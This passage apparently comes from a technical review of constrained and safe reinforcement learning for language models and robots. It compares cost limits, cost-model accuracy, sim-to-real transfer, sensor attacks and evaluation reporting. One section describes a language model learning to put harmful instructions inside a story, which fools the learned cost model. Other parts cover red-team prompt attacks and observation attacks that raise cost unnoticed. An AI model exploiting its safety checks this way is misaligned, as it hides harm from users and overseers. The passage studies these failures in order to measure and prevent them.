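A third proposal constrains the distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD that requires "distributional dominance", which usually means that the share of answers above any given cost must be no larger than in a reference distribution. Low-cost answers therefore cannot offset high-cost ones, but the requirement would be lax if the reference contained many harmful answers.

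To see which conditions detect the problem, take 100 test answers, 90 with a score of −2 and ten with a score of +9:

| Condition | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.9 | Passes |
| 95% upper bound on the average at most 0 | −0.35 | Passes |
| Mean of the worst tenth at most 0 | 9 | Fails |
| Average of max(0, cost) equal to 0 | 0.9 | Fails |
| At most 5% of answers above 0 | 10% | Fails |

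HC-RLHF doesn't solve the problem of compensation, because Chittepu and colleagues chose to bound the average, and testing it with high confidence doesn't change that. Their method is one of the Seldonian algorithms, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as allowing users to specify constraints such as a probability of harm of at most 5%. Such a constraint, applied to the share of harmful answers, would have caught the ten bad ones.

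HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged but could turn a pass into a fail. Someone has to calibrate a limit on this scale against labelled answers before meeting it can count as evidence about harm.

RePO's condition does detect the bad answers, but meeting it exactly is hardly possible because a language model gives nearly every answer some probability. Peng and colleagues themselves describe the search for a model that meets the condition as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". A limit of zero is also less strict than it sounds. An answer with a cost of −0.1 counts as safe, yet it has a 48% chance of being harmful by the cost model's formula. Because RePO trains safe answers only for reward, it may push their costs up towards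 the limit. A limit of −3 for each answer would be more convincing if the cost model's probabilities are accurate.

### When the cost model is wrong

On held-out data, the cost models in Safe RLHF correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 74% to 76% of the time. They correctly classified individual answers as safe or harmful 96% of the time in the first round, but only 85% and 86% of the time in the next two. From the second round on, the data included prompts from deliberate attacks, which may explain the drop.

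An accuracy of 86% is too low to measure a small harm rate. Suppose that 2.45% of answers are harmful and that the cost model misclassifies 14% of both safe and harmful answers. It would flag about 16% of all answers, and only about one in eight of those would be harmful.

Training makes matters worse because it searches for answers with high reward and low predicted cost, and some of these will be mistakes of the cost model. Here are three possible answers to a dangerous request, with invented scores:

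| Answer | Reward | Predicted cost | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | −5 | Safe |
| Plain instructions | 8 | +6 | Harmful |
| The same instructions within a story | 7 | −2 | Harmful |

The cost model scores two answers as safe, and the story earns the higher reward of the two, so training favours it. Once the language model has learned to write such stories, its average predicted cost is −2 and the multiplier falls. The cost model's accuracy on old data can stay high because those data contain few stories of this kind. RLHF methods usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, which limits this exploitation of the cost model but doesn't remove it.

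An evaluator who scores the trained model with the cost model used in training will miss the failure. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of safety judgements, compares Alpaca-7B's costs before and after Safe RLHF using a fixed cost model, and describes the shift towards lower costs as an improvement in harmlessness. Training did lower the predicted cost, but a separate judgement is needed to determine how much of that drop was a real reduction in harm.

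Dai and colleagues trained new cost models on data from all three rounds to score their results. This is better than reusing an old cost model, but the new models were trained on labels from the same annotation scheme and may miss whatever it misses. The human labels are stronger evidence. GPT-4 ratings are a cheaper second check, and they were broadly similar to human ratings for harmlessness, with a gain of 268 Elo points compared with 238 from human judges. The difference was larger for helpfulness, with a gain of 245 points from GPT-4 and 364 from human judges.

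Another weakness is the coverage of the adversarial prompts. From the second round, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training set. They kept 10% of the prompts from each attack phase for evaluation. The final model had therefore trained on prompts much like those in its test, and many of the attacks had targeted earlier versions. The 2.45% harm rate on this set doesn't show how often a new attacker would succeed against the final model. Measuring that would require new attacks on the final model, with people judging the answers, including those the cost model classifies as safe. The test should also include conversations, since Safe RLHF covers only single answers and a user can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking questions.

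### Learned costs compared with true ones

A learned cost can be tested directly in robot simulations, which have a true cost to compare it with, but not with language models, which have none. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained agents without access to the true costs, using cost models that learned only from comparisons between episodes and from labels marking each episode as safe or unsafe.

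Their main finding is that a policy can satisfy the learned constraint while violating the true one, even if the cost model ranks and labels every episode correctly. Suppose the true limit is 20, nine episodes have a cost of 10, and one has a cost of 160, perhaps because the robot got stuck after a first collision. The true average is 25, which violates the limit. A learned model might score the nine good episodes −1 and the bad one +5. The average score is −0.4, so the learned constraint holds. Comparisons and labels show that the bad episode is unsafe and worse than the others, but they contain little information about how much worse.

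Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" to the training. It pushes the scores of unsafe episodes above a positive value δ rather than above zero, which gives these episodes more weight in the average. During policy training, it uses a small number of new labels to adjust δ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

The comparison below covers four of their six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. The entries are rewards and true costs. All the methods use a Lagrange multiplier, and the standard cost model is the Safe RLHF cost model adapted to robots.

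| Task and true limit | Trained with true costs | Standard cost model | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 at 20.7 | 24.3 at 27.0 | 23.4 at 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 at 36.2 | 4.1 at 41.9 | 3.2 at 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 at 38.3 | 9.0 at 50.8 | 8.7 at 37.5 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit, 5 | 5,876 at 5.0 | 5,948 at 5.9 | 5,247 at 4.9 |

With the standard cost model, the learned constraint appeared to hold, but the true costs ended 18% to 35% above the limit. PbCRL stayed within the limit on all four tasks, though on Push it earned about a third less reward than training with true costs. A learned constraint can also be far too strict. RLSF, another method that learns from preferences, had a cost of only 4.3 on Button, but its reward was −2.0.

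On Goal, Li and colleagues tried simply giving the standard model a lower limit. This reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety than PbCRL. They add that a designer who has only human judgements wouldn't know how far to lower the limit. Their own method has the same difficulty to some extent, because they used the true costs to show that a starting value of 1 for δ worked better than 0.1 or 2.

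The experiments also assume that the feedback contains no errors. Human judgements are much noisier, and the annotators for Safe RLHF agreed with one another on safety in only 66.5% of cases. The results for the standard cost model are therefore probably better than a designer should expect with human labels.

Li and colleagues also ran a small test on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the Safe RLHF data. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers:

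| Method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

The predicted costs of Safe RLHF and PbCRL are almost the same, but the judge more often chose PbCRL's answer as the less harmful of the two. Either the cost model failed to detect a real difference, or the judge picked up one that people wouldn't, and human labels would be needed to decide. Win rates also don't measure how often answers are harmful, since the better of two answers can still be harmful.

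### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a plain-language instruction such as "find a bed". *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one in simulated homes using a Lagrange multiplier. Its costs come from programmed rules, not learned predictions. The robot incurs a cost when, for example, it gets stuck in a corner, hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see, knocks over fragile objects near its target, or touches a hot stove.

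The starting model, SPOC, had learned by imitation. FLaRe trains it further for success alone, and a variant subtracts the costs from the reward as a fixed penalty. These are the success rates and average costs per episode on the test tasks:

| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Find it and pick it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0% at 13.5 | 86.0% at 10.3 | 14.0% at 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% at 12.4 | 91.2% at 7.1 | 60.5% at 43.4 |
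| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% at 4.8 | 91.8% at 7.5 | 45.0% at 18.2 |
| Constrained training | 86.5% at 1.9 | 92.8% at 0.4 | 63.7% at 8.1 |

Constrained training had the lowest cost and the highest success rate of these methods on every task. Safety and success seem to conflict less here than in many robot benchmarks, probably because repeatedly bumping into furniture also slows the robot's search.

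The cost limit was 20% of the cost at which FLaRe settled in training, or about 2.3 for finding an object. A relative limit like this measures progress over a baseline but doesn't establish what is acceptable in a home, and a more dangerous baseline would make it looser. The published figures leave some doubt about whether even this limit was met on the hardest task. The paper gives the cost as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another, and a fifth of FLaRe's test cost, 8.67, lies between them.

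Coverage of dangerous situations in training mattered as much for these robots as for language models. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the specially designed dangers, its safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The multiplier worked the same way in both cases, but the robot trained in simple scenes had met fewer situations that required care.

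Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safety became largely independent of success, so that the robot behaves safely even when it fails its task. The evidence for this is weaker than for the lower costs. Failed episodes still tended to have higher costs, with a correlation of −0.18 between success and cost, compared with −0.39 for FLaRe. A correlation at least as strong as −0.18 would arise by chance 1.4% of the time, which is above the paper's significance threshold of 1% but below the more common 5%.

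*VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective that nothing enforces once the robot is running. The objection is fair, because an average cost of 1.9 per episode can still include occasional serious accidents. *VLSA* proposes adding a constraint layer that needs no further training, similar to the filters described earlier. Such a layer can keep an arm away from an obstacle whose location is known. A rule such as "do not knock over the fragile things next to the cup" is harder to enforce this way, because the layer must first identify which things are fragile.

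### Whether constraints only move the problem

These experiments give some evidence on the criticism, raised in the background section, that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that costs can be learned and may transfer well between tasks. They also expected that separating "do"s from "don't"s would make learning easier.

Safe RLHF supports this expectation. Annotators agreed with one another in 69.0% of cases on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but in only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Ordinary RLHF with the overall preferences also improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

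The claim about transfer remains largely untested. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in every round, even though the task stayed the same and only the prompts and the language model changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety methods for language models don't carry over directly to robots, so they wrote their rules by hand. To test transfer properly, researchers would need to train a cost model and a reward model on one task, use both unchanged on another, and compare how well each still matches human judgements there.

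Part of the criticism would still apply to a cost model that predicted human labels perfectly, because people have to decide what the labels mean. One of the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which covers discussions of divisive issues. Under that definition, a balanced answer about an election could count as harmful. The people who write the annotators' instructions decide whether it does, and measuring the resulting cost will not show whether they decided well.

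## Changed conditions and physical robots

The expected cost C(π) is an average over the episodes that a policy produces in one particular environment. If the robot becomes heavier or a sensor drifts, the same policy produces different episodes, and its cost can change although nobody has retrained it. Conditions can change in several ways, which affect different parts of the CMDP:

| Change | Example for the wheeled robot | What differs from training |
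|---|---|---|
| New layouts of the same kind | Hazards in new places | Nothing except the random draw |
| Changed physics | A heavier load, worn tyres | How states follow from actions |
| Disturbed sensors | Hazards appear farther away than they are | What the policy receives, but not the true state |
| Changed task | Pushing a box instead of reaching a goal | The reward, and usually the situations the robot meets |

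### Why small changes can break a limit

When a safety limit keeps an agent from earning more reward, the best policy's cost equals the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* for agents that can mix policies. If the best policy's cost were below the limit, the agent could follow a more rewarding but less safe policy some of the time and earn more without exceeding the limit. A well-trained agent therefore has no safety margin, and any change that raises its cost causes a violation.

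Small differences also add up over an episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a standard bound on the difference in discounted cost between a simulator and the real environment. If the starting states have the same distribution and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε at each step, the bound is

γ · ε · c_max / (1 − γ)²,

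where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the real cost could be 9.9 higher than the simulated one. In a simulator without randomness the bound is useless, because even a tiny change in friction leads to a different next state with certainty, so ε is 1.

### New layouts

Ray and colleagues redraw Safety Gym's layouts at the start of every episode because they were concerned that many older benchmarks required little or no generalisation. The positions vary continuously, so an agent almost never sees the same layout twice and cannot keep its cost low by memorising a route.

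They do not divide the layouts into training and test sets, although their software supports this. For layouts of the same kind, dividing them would add little, since every new episode is already a test on an unseen layout. But an agent that passes these tests may still fail where hazards are closer together than in training. To check this, an experimenter could train an agent only on layouts with hazards at least half a metre apart, then test it on layouts with narrower gaps.

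### Changed mass and friction

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) changed the physics of Safety-Gymnasium's Point robot after training. They scaled its mass and friction by eight factors each, from 0.5 to 1.5, for 64 combinations. With 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, the robot coasts three times as far before stopping, so a policy that used to stop it just short of a hazard now lets it slide into the hazard.

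They trained some agents normally and others with random noise mixed into their actions, as a substitute for unfamiliar physics. With a noise weight of 0.29, for example, each action was 71% the policy's choice and 29% noise. Most of the agents in the study were safe under the original physics. These are their average costs over the 64 combinations, with the cost in the worst combination in brackets:

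| Noise weight | One hazard, limit 5 | Five hazards, limit 8 | Eight hazards and eight vases, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316.7 (805.1) | 268.6 (862.6) | 89.3 (536.9) |
| 0.12 | 438.1 (873.5) | 179.2 (842.8) | 34.2 (89.7) |
| 0.29 | 0.1 (3.2) | 18.1 (95.7) | 168.2 (859.0) |

Without noise, the average cost was between 3.6 and 63 times the limit. The agent trained with a weight of 0.29 met the limit under all 64 combinations on the first task, but on the third it did worse than the agent trained without noise. Zubia and colleagues warn that the table cannot show which noise weight is best, because the figures come from a single batch of agents. The differences between runs may be large. An agent with a randomness bonus of 0.0 in another of their tables should resemble the agent in the first row of this one, but its worst cost on the first task was 147.4 instead of 805.1.

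These agents' only task was to move around safely. Zubia and colleagues call them guides, because each one then helped a second agent, the student, learn to reach goals under changed physics. The student controlled the robot until the first cost of an episode, and then the guide took over. A student whose guide had trained with noise was safe almost from the start on the five-hazard task with the heaviest robot and the lowest friction.

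Even the guide with the excellent result on the first task, which was safe by itself, was sometimes of little help to its student under the worst physics. A likely reason is that the student led the robot into situations that the guide would have avoided and had never learned to escape. *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) had already described safe transfer as this kind of problem, in which an agent learns in a simple, low-stakes environment and must keep to its constraints in a more complex, high-stakes one.

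### Disturbed sensors

Random sensor noise may do little harm, but an attacker can choose the most harmful errors. Liu and colleagues study observation attacks, in which the attacker can replace each true observation with any other within a fixed distance of it. They measure the resulting increase in cost and change in reward. An attack that raises the cost without lowering the reward is hard to notice because the robot still seems to do its job well.

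One of their attacks looks for the false readings that give the robot the most reward. This can make the robot unsafe, because the best safe policy already gets the most reward possible within the cost limit, so any policy that gets more must break the limit. For example, the robot from earlier sections exactly meets its cost limit of 25 by splitting its episodes evenly between the direct route and the detour. If false readings make it take the direct route 60% of the time, its reward rises from 8 to 8.4 and its cost from 25 to 30.

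In their experiments, this attack was very effective at causing unsafe behaviour, whereas attacks designed to reduce reward did not always work. Training on corrupted observations helped agents keep to their limits. According to *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), earlier studies have found that policies can pass ordinary safety tests and still violate their constraints under attack, with no loss of reward.

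Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the cost under attack. The bound is lower for small errors and for policies whose actions change little when the observation changes. But if the errors can shift 5% of the policy's action probability, γ is 0.99 and no step costs more than 1, the bound is more than 20,000 above the limit. Like CPO's bound, this is far higher than any policy's cost could be. *TCRL* (2026) instead trains a network to estimate the highest cost that bounded observation errors could cause. It applies the limit to this estimate rather than to the ordinary expected cost, so the result depends on how accurate the network is.

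The strongest attack an evaluator finds gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since a stronger one may exist. It also tends to overstate the harm from ordinary sensor faults of the same size, because those errors are not chosen to be as harmful as possible.

### From simulator to robot

Researchers usually prepare an agent for a physical robot with domain randomisation, which means training it in many simulators that differ in properties such as friction and motor strength. The constraint then limits the average cost over all the simulators. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in each of nine simulators and 100 in a tenth, which has a slippery floor. The average is 19, which meets a limit of 25, but if the real floor is slippery, the robot's cost will be about 100.

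As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty for situations in which the simulators disagree:

1. At each step, the program copies the robot's state into several simulators with different physics and applies the same action in each.
2. It calculates the variance of each component of the next state across the simulators and adds these variances up.
3. It multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost of that step.

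If four simulators predict robot positions of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 metres and their predictions are otherwise identical, the variance is 0.0005. With λ = 45, the penalty is 0.0225 per step. A thousand such steps would use up 22.5 of a limit of 25, so the agent learns to prefer movements that the simulators predict consistently.

As and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot:

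| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a fixed goal | Follow commands for speed and turning |
| Cost of a step | The car's kinetic energy if it hits one of three obstacles, plus 1 outside the permitted area | 1 if any joint is in the outer quarter of its range |
| Physical trials | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomisation | Within the limit in simulation, far above it on the car | Within the limit in simulation, far above it on the robot |
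| SPiDR | Within the limit on the car | Within the limit on the robot |

SPiDR's caution did not make the robots worse at their tasks. The car trained with ordinary domain randomisation often overshot its goal, so it earned less reward than the slower SPiDR car. On the Go1, policies from the two methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware.

Training with a lower cost limit is a simpler remedy, but it was not enough on the race car. When As and colleagues tried limits of 7.5 and 0, the car's real cost fell but stayed too high, and with a limit of 0 the training method failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A wider range of simulators did not help either. In a simulated version of the experiment, they widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and domain randomisation still led to violations. The training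 simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, which changing the throttle setting cannot reproduce.

SPiDR's theorem guarantees safety if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. Nobody knows that effect in advance, so As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large λ and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment may well be safe, but this procedure fits the final λ to the robot used for the test. New trials after λ is chosen, preferably on a second robot or another surface, would be better evidence of transfer.

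### What physical trials can miss

Hardware studies usually have few trials, and five trials without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of 45%. The trials are also often similar. The race car always started from roughly the same place, with the goal and obstacles in fixed positions, so its five trials tested the change in physics but not new layouts.

The sensors limit which costs an experimenter can measure. As and colleagues chose joint angles for the Go1 because the robot measures them accurately. A joint near the end of its range is a warning sign that does no damage by itself, so it is a convenient cost for experiments but weak evidence about falls or injuries. For the car, they tracked positions with cameras and estimated speed with a filter that smooths out brief changes. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so if the filter underestimated the speed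 at impact by 10%, it would underestimate the cost by 19%.

Backup controllers and human operators create a different problem by preventing the failures that the evaluator wants to count. Suppose that 2 of 100 trials end in a collision and an operator stops another 8. The collision rate is 2%, but without the operator it could have been between 2% and 10%. As and colleagues do not mention interventions or emergency stops in their description of the trials, so readers cannot calculate this range for their results.

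### Testing a policy before it controls the robot

Physical trials expose people and equipment to a policy that may be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess propose a test, Dejavu, that uses only data from the policy already in service. Suppose this policy takes a shortcut in 10 of 100 episodes, at a cost of 50 each time, and a new policy would take it twice as often. The test gives those 10 episodes a weight of 2, so it estimates the new policy's cost as 10 × 2 × 50 / 100 = 10 per episode without running that policy on the robot.

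The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its actions. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 actions, the episode's weight is about 21,000, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. New policies should therefore stay close to the old one. Dejavu also caps the weights, but a cap that takes effect makes the new policy look safer than it is. Evaluators can detect this by checking the average weight, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when the cap reduces any weights.

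The test calculates an upper confidence bound that remains valid however often somebody looks at the data, and it approves the new policy once the bound falls within the limit. Errors would normally accumulate over repeated updates, so in the simplest version of the procedure, successive tests may use a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of the total permitted error, fractions that never add up to more than 1. The experiments allowed a 10% probability that at least one deployed policy would exceed the limit, including 2.5% for the first policy.

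Tangri and Calliess ran 20 training runs on each of three tasks, with a second simulator in place of the real world. Dejavu met its guarantee on all three and got more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe but needed a penalty tuned for each task. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, got the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

The method needs a lot of data. The budget on the two robot tasks was 10 million steps, or about 22 hours of driving for CRAX's Point robot. The guarantee covers only the average cost and assumes that episodes are independent and the physics doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems in continuous operation do not meet these conditions.

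### A report on a transfer test

To judge a claim of transfer, a reader needs results for the same policy before and after each change, with the same definition of cost. The report should give the range of conditions in training and in the test, and say which settings the researchers chose after seeing test results. It should also cover several training runs. For one policy with a limit of 25, the central table might look like this, with invented results:

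| Condition | Episodes | Reward | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Stopped by operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator, new layouts | 1,000 | 20.1 | 21 | 24% | – |
| Worst of 64 combinations of mass and friction | 1,000 | 19.5 | 24 | 33% | – |
| Strongest sensor attack found | 1,000 | 20.4 | 31 | 52% | – |
| Physical robot | 30 | 18.0 | 23 | 30% | 4 |

This policy tolerates the tested changes in physics but not the sensor attack, a difference that would not be visible from the reward alone. The average cost of 23 on the physical robot appears to meet the limit, but it includes four episodes that the operator stopped early. If those episodes had an average cost of 10 when they were stopped and would have averaged 60 if completed, the robot's overall average would have been 29.7 without the operator's intervention. The report should therefore give the cost of each stopped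 episode and the reason for stopping it.
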